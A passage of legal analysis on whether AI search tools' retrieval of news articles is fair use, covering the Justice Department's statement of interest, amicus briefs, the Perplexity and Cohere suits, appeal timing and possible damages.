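The Justice Department can tell a court the government's view in a case to which the government is not a party. The department's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) argues that training language models on copyrighted text is fair use, but it does not address retrieval. The statement is dated and court-stamped 1 September, although some reports date it to 3 or 4 September.

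The government's statement divides an AI company's activity into collecting data, training, and producing outputs, which it describes as the model's responses based on its training and any filters. At the output stage, an AI search tool also copies a new article after the user asks a question. The statement's three categories don't cover this copy, so neither side can claim that the statement resolves the issue.

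The publishers can still use the government's reasoning. The government calls training transformative because the copying helps build a model that learns patterns of language, while the author's purpose is to entertain or educate readers. Fetching a storm report to answer a question about the storm does not build a model. The government also insists that courts judge each use separately, so a win for OpenAI on training would not cover Browse. In a footnote, it notes that publishers can sell AI developers special access to real-time and paywalled content whether or not training is fair use. This supports the publishers' argument that a market for fresh articles exists, but the government does not say that the companies must pay for articles on open websites.

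The government's arguments help OpenAI more on market harm. The government argues that an output which competes with an article without resembling its protected expression causes no harm that counts under the fourth factor. This argument covers outputs in general, so it would also apply to an answer that used retrieval to report the hour of landfall in new words. The government also argues that a few unusual reproductions could not justify an order blocking a model's outputs generally. If Stein agreed, a publisher that proved ten infringing Copilot answers might win damages for those articles but not an order shutting the product down.

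None of this binds Stein. The government says he owes no deference to the Copyright Office's theory that AI output can harm authors by flooding the market. It cites *Loper Bright*, the 2024 Supreme Court decision under which judges interpret statutes for themselves, and the same rule lets him disregard the Justice Department's interpretation. The government does not discuss the Copyright Office's passage on retrieval, which the publishers can still cite.

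### The 56 outside briefs

Albanese (2026), in *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, counted 52 briefs by the 30 October deadline, with 26 supporting the plaintiffs, 18 the defendants and eight neither side. A week later, Stein accepted 56 briefs, including three more for the plaintiffs and one more for the defendants.

Most of the briefs concern training. Hendrix lists trade groups for publishers, record companies and screenwriters on the plaintiffs' side, along with the economist Joseph Stiglitz and the filmmaker Ken Burns. Technology trade groups, library associations, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the AI companies Midjourney and Runway support OpenAI and Microsoft. The Wikimedia Foundation's brief is the clearest attempt to separate retrieval from training, and it favours the publishers on retrieval.

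A brief's label can mislead readers about which side it helps. Hendrix lists the copyright scholar Matthew Sag as supporting neither side, but Rijo reports that OpenAI included him in a post quoting 20 filings that back fair use for training. Creative Artists Agency and the Human Consent Foundation said they advocated no outcome, although Hendrix thinks their argument that licensing is workable favours the plaintiffs. Counting briefs is therefore a poor way to predict the ruling, and a judge need not follow any of them.

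A brief on licensing for AI training could also matter for retrieval. The Association of American Publishers filed it with other groups, including the Copyright Clearance Center, whose licensing system for photocopied journal articles helped the publishers win *Texaco*. The Center's involvement gives Stein a concrete precedent for collecting small payments from many users. But Texaco's scientists wanted whole articles from a known group of journals, whereas Browse may need one sentence from a site that belongs to no licensing scheme.

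The parties were still filing on fair use in late November. In October, according to Albanese, Stein struck a study suggesting that AI-written books were displacing books by people, after OpenAI said the study's author had failed to disclose a funding conflict. The author denies the conflict, but the plaintiffs did not oppose the motion. Excluding the study weakens the evidence for market dilution in the books cases but does not affect the claim that an answer replaces the article it draws on.

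### What the Perplexity cases can test

The cases against Perplexity are better suited than those against OpenAI to a ruling on retrieval alone. Perplexity's main product is an answer engine, and the central claims are about articles that it collects and uses to write answers. A judge could rule on fair use without first deciding whether building a general-purpose model was transformative.

The *Dow Jones* case is the oldest of these suits. Dow Jones, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, and the *New York Post* sued Perplexity in October 2024. Perplexity argued that the case belonged in California, where it has its headquarters, but the court rejected that argument in August 2025. The publishers' evidence could show which articles Perplexity stored and which it fetched live. Perplexity's public documents don't make this clear.

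Dow Jones also sells current business news, which many people use Perplexity to get. Perplexity logs showing that subscribers had asked for *Journal* stories and then cancelled would be much better evidence of substitution than a general fall in web traffic. But the *Journal*'s paywall could help Perplexity's defence. If Perplexity relied on free sites that had summarised a *Journal* story, Dow Jones would have to show that those summaries, or the answers, contained the *Journal*'s own expression.

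*Britannica* raises the problem of short works. An answer that gives a dictionary's definition of one word may use the whole entry, and the person asking rarely needs anything more. Google stopped showing snippets from dictionaries in its book search for this reason. The third factor would depend partly on whether a publisher can treat each entry as a separate work, because one definition is a tiny part of the dictionary. Perplexity may also argue that some definitions are so short and factual that there are few other ways to write them. The case could show how much protection a reference publisher has when its product is quick answers, but it would be a poor guide for a long magazine feature.

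The suits by the Times and the *Chicago Tribune* are closer to the ordinary dispute over news. They may also produce the best evidence on licensing, since the Times already allows Amazon to show summaries and excerpts of its journalism. The judge could compare the uses Amazon licensed with Perplexity's. If they were nearly the same, and Amazon got no other significant benefit from the deal, Perplexity would find it hard to argue that there is no licensing market for such uses. The Times also sent Perplexity a demand to stop in October 2024, more than a year before it sued, so Perplexity could not plausibly treat the newspaper's later silence as permission.

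CNN's suit covers text, pictures and videos, and the pictures and videos are harder to use without copying expression. Software can state in new words when a storm made landfall, but it cannot display a photograph of the flooded harbour without showing the photographer's work. For a small image that links to CNN's page, Perplexity would rely on *Kelly* and *Perfect 10*, the search-engine thumbnail cases. A full-size image inside an answer would be closer to the unlicensed picture in *Romanova*. The court might therefore reach different results for different types of material.

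Perplexity's early motions are mostly about whether it is responsible for what appears in its answers. If it wins them, the publishers may still pursue claims over copies that readers never see. Fair use would then concern only those copies, though the publishers would want to show the answers as evidence of the copying's purpose. If Perplexity loses, the judge could consider the fetching and the answer together, and that ruling would be more useful to other AI search companies. Either way, the plaintiffs will probably seek a large sample of user conversations, and they can cite the order requiring OpenAI to produce 20 million.

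### What the Cohere case can test

The publishers' lawsuit against Cohere can test whether a company may show users the fetched article along with an answer, as Cohere's "Under the Hood" panel allegedly did. Cohere might argue that the panel lets people check an answer's source. A link would provide that benefit without giving users a free copy, so I think Cohere's claim to need the panel is weak.

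The case is less suited to deciding whether an ordinary short summary infringes, because a jury could find that the publishers' near-verbatim examples infringe without deciding whether a three-sentence paraphrase would.

Ordinary use may also be harder to measure than in the ChatGPT case, because some of Cohere's business customers run its models on their own systems and Cohere may not hold all the conversations. The publishers might then have to rely on the public demonstration their investigators used, and Cohere would argue that its paying customers use Command differently. If the case reaches summary judgment, the burden of proving fair use may matter more than in the other cases, because Cohere would need evidence of how its customers use Command and might not have it.

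### How far a ruling would reach

A decision by Stein would bind the parties in his case but not Failla or McMahon, who work in the same courthouse and would surely read it. It also would not necessarily decide whether copying by later versions of ChatGPT is fair use. OpenAI's brief describes Browse partly in the past tense, and the company added a separate search crawler in 2024. If ChatGPT now draws on a larger stored index than it did in the period the evidence covers, a publisher could argue that the new copying needs a new analysis.

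A final judgment would affect people outside the case unequally. Under *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), a federal court may stop a defendant from disputing an issue that it has already litigated and lost against someone else. Another newspaper might use a final judgment against OpenAI to do this, if the articles and the copying were similar enough. If OpenAI won, it could not use the victory to stop a newspaper that had taken no part in the case from making its own arguments, but that newspaper would still have to persuade a judge to disagree with Stein.

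Only an appeal can produce a binding rule for the Manhattan court. The Second Circuit's decisions bind federal trial courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, so its ruling on Browse would govern the Perplexity and Cohere cases wherever the facts matched. A court in California, Google's home state, could decline to follow that ruling if Google faced a copyright suit there over AI Overviews. The Supreme Court could settle a disagreement between the appeals courts, but it chooses which cases to hear.

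A publisher or AI company cannot always appeal a ruling immediately. If Stein denied summary judgment on Browse because facts were in dispute, the case would normally go to trial first. He could ask the Second Circuit to hear an important legal question early, as Judge Bibas asked the Third Circuit to do in the Ross case. If he made a final decision on the Browse claims while other claims remained, he could also enter a separate judgment on the Browse claims to allow an appeal.

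If Stein ruled in March 2027 and the losing side appealed promptly, the Second Circuit would decide between October 2028 and February 2029 at the pace of two earlier appeals. The Third Circuit ruled about 19 months after Bibas's decision, and the Second Circuit took about 23 months to affirm the trial judge's ruling in the Google Books case.

The parties may settle before that. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion in September 2025, after Judge Alsup's split ruling on its copying of books. In Stein's case, the possible damages depend heavily on how he counts the works. The Copyright Act normally sets a minimum of $750 per infringed work for owners who qualify for statutory damages. The Times's claims cover 6,030,928 articles published between 1928 and 2024, or about $4.5 billion at that minimum. If he instead counted each daily issue as one work, there would be roughly 35,000 works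 and the minimum would be about $27 million.

Those sums assume that OpenAI copied every article and that the Times owns each one and registered it in time, which OpenAI disputes. They cover training as well as retrieval, and most of the works are too old to be typical of what Browse fetches. But the difference shows why a ruling on damages could push the parties to settle before the Second Circuit considers whether an AI search answer is fair use.
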